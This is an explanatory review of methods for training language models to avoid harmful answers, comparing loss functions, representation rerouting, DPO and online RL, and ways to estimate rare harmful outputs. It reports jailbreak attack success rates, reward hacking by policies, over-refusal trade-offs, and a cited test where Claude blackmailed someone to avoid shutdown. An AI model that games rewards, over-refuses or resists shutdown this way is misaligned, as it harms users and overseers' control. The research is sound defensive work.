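In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) measured harmfulness. They wanted to make a model safe during supervised fine-tuning, using harmful answers but no refusals. The simplest penalty for a harmful answer y⁻ to a prompt x is −log(1 − π(y⁻ | x)), which falls as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. This penalty treats all other answers as equally good, so the probability can move to a paraphrase of the harmful one.

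Their alternative uses the earth mover's distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between outcomes. Moving it further costs more. At each position in a harmful answer, Lu and colleagues compare the model's predictions for the next token with the token that actually comes next. The cost of moving probability between two tokens is the cosine distance between their embeddings, which is 0 if these point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Since the harmful answer has only one token at each position, the distance is simply

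distance = Σ π(v) · [1 − cos(e(v), e(w))]

where w is the harmful token, e(v) is the embedding of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Training tries to increase this distance.

Suppose the next word of a harmful answer is "pick", and the model might instead write "force", which is at distance 0.2 from "pick", or "sorry", which is at distance 1.

| | "pick" | "force" | "sorry" | Simple penalty | Earth mover's distance |
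|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.12 |
| Probability moves to "force" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Probability moves to "sorry" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

The simple penalty is the same in the last two rows, but the distance is much larger when the model moves to "sorry". In practice, Lu and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the distance. This bound depends on the gap between the harmful token's embedding and the average embedding of the model's predictions, and is also larger for "sorry".

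The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 1,000 harmful answers. The table shows how many of Llama-7B's responses to 518 dangerous or hateful prompts were then classified as harmful by OpenAI's moderation tool. The last column is for an earlier method that trains on a stronger model's safe responses to dangerous prompts.

| Dangerous prompts in training | Earth mover's distance | Simple penalty | Training on safe responses |
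|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 500 | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| 300 | 4 | 12 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 80 |

With 1,000 harmful answers, the simple penalty worked as well as the distance penalty, so the network generalised from the listed answers without any measure of meaning. The distance penalty helped most when data were scarce. On Llama-13B with 100 examples, it left 6 harmful responses, compared with 74 for the simple penalty. It didn't reduce general answer quality. On AlpacaEval, Llama-7B scored 57.4 with the distance penalty, 54.5 with the simple penalty and 56.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

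This is direct evidence that a penalty can cover many harmful answers at once. However, the models were old, and the prompts were plain requests, not jailbreaks. The method also compares single tokens, not whole answers. It can make "force" less likely along with "pick" at one point in a sentence, but it does not directly penalise a paraphrase that starts differently. The method also depends on the embeddings. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so "can" and "cannot" may have similar embeddings, and the penalty could discourage the change that would turn compliance into a refusal.

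### Redirecting internal states

A model's internal states can link answers that share few words. Zou and colleagues used this idea in 2024 for representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers. The method trains on harmful prompt-response pairs and harmless ones. At a chosen layer, it compares the state h′ of the model in training with the state h of the original model:

loss = a · ‖h_harmless − h′_harmless‖² + b · max(0, cos(h_harmful, h′_harmful))

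where a and b are weights. The first term keeps harmless states where they were. The second turns each harmful state away from its original direction and falls to zero once the two are at right angles. No response's probability appears in the loss. If two explanations of lock-picking produce similar states, turning one away should turn the other away as well, even in another language.

The loss doesn't specify where the harmful states should go, so the model often produces incoherent text, which is safe but less useful than a refusal. In the DOOR experiments, the method was the best defence against multi-turn attacks but a weak one against prefilling.

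Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the harmful states a destination. Their triplet loss compares distances between three states at a time. If c is the average of the new harmful states in a batch, the two main terms are

harmful: max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + margin)

harmless: max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + margin)

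where d is a distance. A harmful state has to be closer to c than to its original position, by at least the margin. A harmless state has to be closer to its original position than to c. With a margin of 1, a harmful state that is 2 from c and 4 from its old position has no loss, while one that is 3 from both has a loss of 1. The harmful states therefore gather in one place, away from the harmless ones. A KL penalty also keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

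Collecting informative harmful states is difficult because a safety-trained model usually refuses plain harmful requests. In one version of the defence, Simko and colleagues insert a small network between two layers and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. They then use the resulting states to train the defence.

The training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples. The first three columns of the table give attack success rates. REINFORCE-GCG is a variant of the GCG jailbreak. The embedding attack directly changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it requires access to the weights. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

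| Training | REINFORCE-GCG (HarmBench judge) | Embedding attack (HarmBench judge) | Embedding attack (StrongReject judge) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with attack network | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

The two judges gave very different results for the embedding attack. Simko and colleagues think this is because the HarmBench judge tends to classify a response as harmful based on its first few tokens, even if the rest is nonsense. The test used only 41 requests, so the gap between 12.2% and 4.9% is three requests. On Mistral-7B, the triplet loss again did better than circuit breakers, but the model remained more vulnerable than Llama.

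Simko and colleagues also tested whether the method reaches variants of a harmful answer. They took 159 harmful behaviours and altered the prompts and responses by capitalising random letters or translating the text into five languages. For each variant, they divided the distance its state moved during training by the distance the original's state moved, then took the smallest ratio for each behaviour. A ratio near 1 means training moved even the least affected variant about as far as the original. The smallest ratios averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for both versions of the triplet loss.

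The defence therefore carried over to rewritings of the same content. But the ratio measures how far the states moved, not what the model wrote. A translation is also an easier test than an answer that describes a different way to commit the same crime.

### Harmless answers close to harmful ones

A penalty that covers all answers with similar meanings can also suppress harmless ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) shares the word "kill" with a dangerous request. A locksmith's lesson may share nearly all its content with a burglar's guide.

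Lu and colleagues used XSTest to measure how often models refused harmless prompts as training progressed. These refusals increased as the models became safer. Results for the earth mover's distance, the simple penalty and training on safe responses all lay along the same curve, so the distance penalty made training more efficient but did not improve the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Over-refusal appeared even though the data for the two penalties contained no refusals.

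To correct it, Lu and colleagues added 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the dangerous ones, with helpful answers from another language model. Llama-7B then became less safe than it had been without them. When the team strengthened the penalty to compensate, the model sometimes replied in languages other than English.

Methods that act on internal states similarly depend on their examples of harmful and harmless text. Simko and colleagues warn that their models may write incoherent text if they mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. Their harmless training data came from general conversations about subjects such as art, history and technology, which are mostly easy to tell apart from jailbreaks. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but those questions also bear little resemblance to harmful requests. Simko and colleagues did not report how often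 their models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, so the effect on users such as novelists and locksmiths is unknown.

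## Does sampling from the model during training close the gap?

Most of the remedies so far train on a fixed set of responses. If training makes some other harmful answer more likely, that answer is still missing from the data. On-policy training has the model write new responses as it learns, and a reward model or safety checker scores them. A harmful answer that gains probability then appears more often among the samples, gets a low score and becomes less likely again.

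### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO build on the policy gradient, which moves the parameters in the direction

E[(R(y) − R̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where E is the average over responses that the current policy writes, R(y) is a response's reward and R̄ is the average reward. Responses that score above average become more likely, and those that score below average become less likely.

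Suppose a checker gives the two safe responses in the four-response example a reward of 1, and the harmful answers A and B a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.20. If each response has its own logit, the update changes each logit in proportion to π(y) · (R(y) − R̄), which is +0.08 for each safe response, −0.10 for A and −0.06 for B. A step of size 10 lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.21, without anyone having to list B in advance.

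The push also grows if B becomes more common. In the earlier example, NPO against A alone produced a policy that gave B 85% of the time. Starting from that policy, the same update would push B's logit down about twice as hard.

In practice, developers estimate the average from a few samples. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are refusals with a reward of 1 and one is a harmful answer with a reward of 0, the harmful answer scores −2.6 and each refusal +0.4. If all eight are refusals or all eight are harmful, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

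The scores in a group sum to zero, so if each answer has its own logit, the update doesn't directly change the logit of a harmful answer outside the group. In that step, the answer is in the same position as an unpaired harmful output under DPO. But the next group comes from the updated model, so an answer that has become more likely has a better chance of appearing in it.

### Rare harmful answers

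This correction works only for answers that the model actually samples. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 800 samples is

1 − 0.9999^800 ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 samples of the same prompt. Until the answer appears, its probability falls only if the network generalises from other harmful answers. A jailbreak can also make an answer common that is very rare after a plain request, so it matters which prompts the developers sample from.

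### Sampling once or throughout training

Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs from the model itself, but only once, before training. The compliant answers that later gained probability never entered the data, so no training signal lowered their probability again.

Iterative DPO draws new pairs from the latest model between rounds of training. Online DPO draws them throughout training, and PPO and GRPO also keep scoring fresh responses. Generating text is slow, so each of these methods takes longer than training on a fixed dataset.

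### Coverage

Coverage is how well the data represent what the trained policy may produce. When the data come from the reference model, researchers measure coverage with the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). A ratio of 1,000 means that the trained policy is 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce a given response.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two conditions on the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every possible policy and response. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while reinforcement learning with a learned reward needs only local coverage, provided the reward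 is bounded.

Like Xu and colleagues, they use a counterexample with a third response that the reference model never gives. Suppose DPO learns a reward for each of the other two that is just 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, the policy gives each of them about 9.5% less probability than it should, and the missing probability goes to the third response. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so RLHF's KL penalty would rule this policy out.

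Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so global coverage technically holds for them. But C must then be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability, so it can exceed 10^100 for long responses. The error bound for DPO grows in proportion to C, so it is too loose to be useful. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for local coverage can also be very large, and they have to assume that it is reasonably small. Their result explains why sampling has an advantage but doesn't show that a policy trained this way is safe.

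They also give an example that favours DPO. Three responses start out equally likely, and the features of one lie halfway between those of the other two. If the middle response is preferred to one of the end responses in the only training pair, training moves the policy towards the other end response, which is not in the pair. For instance, the probability of the rejected response might fall from 0.33 to 0.09 and that of the preferred one to 0.24, while that of the unseen one rises to 0.67. The result is good if the unseen response is the best of the three, but if that response is harmful, the shift is catastrophic likelihood displacement.

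As a compromise, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and computes it on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence from the reference model of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. For safety, however, the penalty can only move B's probability back towards its starting value of 0.30, not below it, because the samples are unlabelled.

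### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a stronger penalty can make up for poor coverage without any sampling. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), makes a small change to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(βφ(w⁺) − βφ(w⁻)), where φ(w) = w + log w

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the ratios π / π_ref for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO uses log w alone, and the extra w comes from adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² over the reference model's responses, so it rises steeply when any response becomes much more likely than under the reference model. The full method also limits how large the difference inside σ can get.

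The KL penalty may be too weak. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to a harmful answer that the reference model produces with a probability of one in a million, and 0 to everything else. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives this answer about 2.2% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.19, but its chi-squared divergence is 232. Under a penalty that combines the two divergences, the best policy gives the answer only about nine times in a million.

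Huang and colleagues prove that the policy χPO trains comes close to the average reward of any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The amount of data needed grows with the average ratio π / π_ref under the target policy. In the four-response example, the reference model refuses 10% of the time, so this average is 10 for a policy that always refuses. The guarantee concerns average reward, so it allows a small chance of a very harmful answer.

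χPO also distinguishes between the two policies that DPO treats as equal. With β at 0.5, and leaving aside the limit on the difference, its loss is 0.01 for the policy that gives the refusal 0.64 and A 0.20, and 0.19 for the policy that gives them 0.032 and 0.01. But the loss still depends only on the two responses in the pair. With separate logits, it starts to lower B's logit once the refusal has gained ground on A, and it does the same to an equally likely harmless answer.

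The experiments used a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. The table shows win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did about equally well at the usual setting (first row), but χPO did better when training was long or the penalty was weak. Huang and colleagues did not test harmful requests.

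### DPO and PPO on safety data

In 2024, Xu and colleagues followed their toy problem with a test on real safety data. They trained Llama-2-7B on the Safe RLHF dataset, treating the more helpful response in a pair as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results with the dataset's official reward and cost models, which they had not used in training. The helpfulness scores are relative to the model released with Safe RLHF.

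| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two harmful responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
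| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Better starting data and cleaner pairs reduced the safety gap between DPO and PPO from 44 percentage points to four, so much of DPO's disadvantage came from the data. Iterative DPO, which used a learned reward model to label fresh pairs in each round, was as safe as PPO. PPO's clearest remaining advantage was its much more helpful answers.

The first round of iterative DPO also used pairs sampled only once, but it did not cause a collapse like the one Razin and colleagues saw. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals. The model that Xu and colleagues sampled from was probably less consistent, so it would have produced more pairs with a clear contrast in safety.

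In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using the same IPO loss for offline and online training. Offline training used a fixed dataset. Online training used pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on that same dataset. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better results on all four datasets. The difference in peak performance was smaller on Anthropic's harmlessness data than on summarisation or helpfulness.

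Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. Neither broader coverage nor better responses in the offline data could convincingly explain the gap, and larger policies did not remove it. Offline training did improve when the data resembled what the starting model would write. Their tests use "coverage" in a different sense from the coverage theory, so the finding about coverage doesn't necessarily contradict it. A fixed dataset can contain a wide variety of responses and still miss the ones that the policy begins to favour during training.

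### When fresh samples help

Later work found that the benefit depends on the quality of the preferred responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced some of the rejected responses with fresh samples from the model. With good preferred responses, replacing 10% of the rejected ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. With poor preferred responses, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case.

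An online version of DPO pairs a fixed preferred response with a rejected response freshly sampled from the policy. For small β, this is provably nearly the same as supervised training on the preferred responses with a KL penalty. The average of ∇ log π(y | x) over a policy's own samples is zero, so lowering the log-probability of every sample equally has no effect on average. In the experiments, the online version scored 37.6 and supervised training scored 35.8.

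A developer who pairs a fixed refusal with whatever the model writes would therefore gain little over training the model to imitate the refusal. To make the model less likely to give harmful answers, the training needs labels that distinguish them from its other samples. Pan and colleagues included no safety benchmark, so they did not test this directly.

One of their theorems states that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that is missing from the data. This cannot be true in general, because the probability of B initially rises in the four-response example.

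*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a more recent comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO won 26% of comparisons and tied 14%, while SAIL, an online method, won 29% and tied none. If a tie counts as half a win, SAIL did slightly worse than DPO, although its average score was slightly better. Online training alone therefore gave no clear improvement here. SAIL with an added KL penalty won 43% and tied 6%.

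### Errors in the reward model

Sampling may not close the gap, because the reward model usually learns from pairs too. If no pair mentions forcing a window, the reward model has no more information about that answer than DPO has. It might score the answer too highly. Sampling would then make the problem worse, because the policy gradient would make the answer more likely each time it appeared, which researchers call reward hacking.

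Huang and colleagues show that even when a reward model is accurate on the reference model's responses, the bound on its error for a new policy grows with the square root of one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. In the example of the one-in-a-million answer, that factor is about 15. The KL penalty limits the damage, as it did in the toy problem by Xu and colleagues, but in this example the harmful answer still becomes 22,000 times as likely.

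Haldar and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they used learned reward models for on-policy safety training. They reduced it by training on a weighted sum of two losses, one for fresh samples scored by the reward model and one for the original preference data, which anchor the policy while it explores.

The objection is right that sampling adds no new human judgements, but in experiments by Tang and colleagues, online training still did better than offline training when both relied on the same human preferences. A likely reason is that online training only needs the preference model to recognise a bad answer after the policy has written it, whereas offline training has to make that answer less probable without ever training on it. This helps only if the model does recognise the answer as bad. Safe RLHF makes that more likely by also training its cost model on safety labels for single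 responses.

### Rewarding refusals with a simple check

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, avoid a learned reward model for dangerous requests altogether. They label each training prompt as harmful or harmless. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe and then answers, and a program checks the answer for standard refusal phrases. The reward is

harmful prompt: R = a · format + b · refusal

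harmless prompt: R = a · format − b · refusal + helpfulness

where a and b are fixed weights, format is 1 if the output has the required structure, and refusal is 1 if the answer is a refusal. A reward model supplies the helpfulness term, which counts only for answers that are better than the average of their group. PPO then trains the model on this reward.

On a dangerous request, only a refusal earns the refusal reward. Provided the prompt has the right label, an answer that explains lock-picking, forcing a window or even a method that nobody anticipated does not earn it. However, the reward does not distinguish harmless alternatives from harmful answers, so suggesting a locksmith earns no more than explaining how to pick the lock.

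The table shows results after fewer than 200 training steps. The middle three columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered. WildGuardTest is a fixed set of jailbreaks.

| Model | WildGuardTest | PAIR | GCG | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 31.6% | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
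| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 27.1% | 44.4% | 11.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 93.1% |

Attack success fell sharply in all three models. Over-refusal also fell in the two smaller models but rose in the larger one. The Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 8.3 percentage points, while both Qwen models improved.

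AlphaAlign combines on-policy sampling with safety reasoning, so sampling may not explain all of its improvement. A method that trains the model to imitate written safety reasoning provides a partial control. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way had an attack success rate of 9.4% on WildGuardTest and 8.6% on PAIR, and it answered only 74.9% of harmless requests. AlphaAlign did better on all three measures. However, the tests checked for refusal phrases before passing the remaining answers to a safety classifier, so they partly measured the behaviour that training had rewarded. The reward also does not cover the model's reasoning, so harmful details there would go unpenalised.

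*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces the single reward with feedback on every token. The model in training writes a response, and a frozen teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at each position. For dangerous requests, the teacher's prompt includes an instruction that makes it more likely to refuse. For harmless ones, it includes an instruction to be helpful. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

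This comparison covers the whole vocabulary at each position, so it can also lower the probability of harmful continuations that the model did not sample. It therefore provides more information per sample than a single reward does. But the teacher replaces the reward model and shares its main weakness. If the teacher would comply with a dangerous request despite its safety instruction, training teaches the model to comply as well.

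## How much harmful output remains, and can it reach zero?

Every remedy makes some harmful answers less likely, but developers also need to know how much probability remains on the answers they did not train on. They can learn little about this from the metrics they monitor during training, and ordinary safety tests miss answers that a model gives only rarely.

### Accuracy and margin

During DPO, developers usually watch preference accuracy and the reward margin. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has gained more log-probability than the rejected one since the start of training. The reward margin is β times the margin m. Neither changes if a third answer becomes more likely. The loss can be an unreliable measure even of general quality. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives examples in which a policy with a lower DPO loss wins fewer comparisons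 than one with a higher loss.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report an extreme case in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. An earlier version of their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model complied with harmful requests. They built preference pairs from that version's own outputs, with a good refusal preferred and a harmful answer rejected. After 153 training steps, accuracy on the pairs was close to 100% and the reward margin had reached 1.03. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its behaviour had not changed on four of the training prompts either.

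The reward of the preferred responses alone was 0.85. With β at 0.1, a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely as before, and the harmful answer paired with it about a sixth as likely. But a particular fifty-token refusal might start with a probability of 10^-20, and multiplying that by 5,000 changes nothing that a user would notice. Menezes and colleagues also point out that DPO scores each token given the correct tokens before it. A refusal can therefore gain a lot of probability in its later tokens while its first token remains unlikely, and a model that writes freely has to produce that first token itself.

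The samples are small. If the true refusal rate were 17%, a test of 16 requests would still find no refusals about 5% of the time. Hu and colleagues got large safety gains from DPO on other models, so the failure is not general. Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply. Their two other attempts with DPO, one using about 28,400 pairs from an outside dataset, also failed to make the model safe. Supervised training on refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests, raised the refusal rate on 218 new harmful requests from at most about 3% to 97.2%.

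### Mistakes by the judge

A refusal rate measures what the model writes, but it depends on the person or program that classifies the answers. In the final Manacá model, a keyword check marked 6 of the 218 responses as something other than a refusal. The researchers read the six and found four refusals in unexpected wording and only one real failure. That puts the rate of harmful answers at about 0.5%, rather than the 2.8% given by the keyword check.

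Menezes and colleagues also used Claude as an automatic judge on a general benchmark with six safety questions. Claude declined to score two of the six, whatever the answer, so the average covered only four. The same gap had gone unnoticed in eight earlier sets of results. They recommend that researchers publish the judge's refusal rate along with the scores.

### One answer per prompt

Most safety tests use one or a few answers to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 per prompt for 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, without any jailbreak. A judge model scored the answers. The middle column of the table is for a single answer made of the most likely token at each step.

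| Model | Prompts with a harmful single answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks almost as safe as Phi-4 when each model answers a prompt once, but when each answers 10,000 times, Llama gives at least one harmful answer on nearly three times as many prompts. Olmo 3, whose training includes a DPO stage, did best, but the five models differ in too many ways for this to count as evidence for DPO.

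Judge errors matter more in a test this large. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the prompts even for a perfectly safe model. But the low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that such errors are rarer. If the judge made them equally often for every model, the rate could be at most about one in 50,000. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag no more than 18% of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, far below the 74% in the table.

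### Scoring an answer that someone wrote down

Researchers can test an unpaired harmful output by writing it out and computing its log-probability before and after training. This takes one pass through the model and works even if the output is too rare to sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this method for most of their tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances.

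The method covers only the exact text someone wrote. Jones and colleagues note that it misses the same instructions with the words in a different order. Suppose a model can explain how to pick a lock in 1,000 different wordings, each with a probability of 0.01%, for a total of 10%. If training halves the probability of the one wording in the test, the test shows a large improvement, but the total may still be 9.995%. A better test would include many paraphrases and several distinct methods, such as drilling out the cylinder or forcing a window.

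Jones and colleagues also tried two alternatives. One measures the probability of a single revealing keyword, given the words that lead up to it. This takes equally little compute, but assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The other samples many answers and counts how many contain the keyword, which comes closest to what developers want to know but takes the most compute.

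### The arithmetic of rare outputs

If a response has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Chance per response | 1,000 responses | 1 million responses | 1 billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
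| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

The same formula limits what a clean test can prove. If 1,000 samples contain no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean samples.

People send language models billions of prompts a day, but most of these are harmless, so n should count only the requests that could lead to a harmful answer. Prompts also differ in risk. Jones and colleagues call p the elicitation probability of a prompt and compute the risk across n different prompts as

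1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In their tests, this overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work.

### Estimating rare outputs from a few hundred samples

Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and then correct for the difference. If q is the unsafe version and π the original, the estimate is the average of

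h(y) · π(y | x) / q(y | x)

over answers y sampled from q, where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.5, in the same proportions. Each harmful sample then counts as 0.0002. About half the samples are harmful, so the average is 0.0001, which is correct. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would be only 5%.

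To make the unsafe version of the model, researchers compute the average difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless examples, then add it to the model's states as it generates text. They can also use this version for only the first few tokens and let the original model finish, which keeps the two output distributions close. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

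The method requires access to the weights. It can also miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely writes, and most estimates are then too low. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples cannot check estimates far below one in 10,000, because those samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

Other groups are working on even rarer outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so three steps of 1% each give one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories.

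### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Even if we know the exact elicitation probability, p, for each of 1,000 prompts, we don't know how high it gets among a million. Jones and colleagues estimate this by extrapolation. They found that −log p for the most dangerous prompts tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10^-1.78, or 1.7%.

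They fit this relationship to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. Most of these tests used the probability of one written-out answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

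The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how attackers adapt to the model. Each fit also relies on only ten prompts, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

A test can also mislead when it resembles the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the example responses reasoned more about ethics. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on ethical problems, worked as well on the test and better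 on the audits.

### Why no response reaches zero

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so no response can have a probability of exactly zero. Even a token whose logit is 30 below the highest can have a probability of about one in 10 trillion. A trained model can therefore approach the zero probabilities in SafeDPO's ideal policy but never reach them.

The rule for choosing tokens can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero. Many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes any answer that needs a discarded token impossible. This removes the rarest outputs, but harmful answers made entirely of fairly likely tokens are still possible, and those matter most.

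Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, build a general argument on this property. They call a training method support-preserving if every response that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. RLHF and DPO both qualify unless something sets probabilities to exactly zero. Their first theorem is that if the total probability of harmful answers is positive before such training, it is still positive afterwards. The proof multiplies each harmful answer's original probability by a positive ratio and adds up the results. The theorem is correct but weak, because it holds even if every ratio is one in a trillion.

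They also argue that adding a filter does not help if it can query the model only a limited number of times, and that the rate of harmful output then stays above some positive constant. This cannot hold for a filter that can refuse every request, so they must be assuming that the filter has to pass on one of the model's answers. Even then, the constant can be tiny. If a filter recognises harm perfectly and draws four answers, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, it fails only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 100 million requests. Dutt and colleagues do prove, given a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient filter can recognise harm in some cases, but they construct those cases for the proof.

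Dutt and colleagues used filters to choose among up to 64 answers to adversarial prompts. With the simplest filter, the harmful rate of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They describe this as a plateau above zero, although going from 16 to 64 queries still cut the rate by a quarter. Keywords determined both the filter's choices and the final labels, and the Manacá audit shows how inaccurate a keyword count can be. Dutt and colleagues warn against treating these rates as definitive lower bounds, and they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

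### Can a prompt bring back a rare behaviour?

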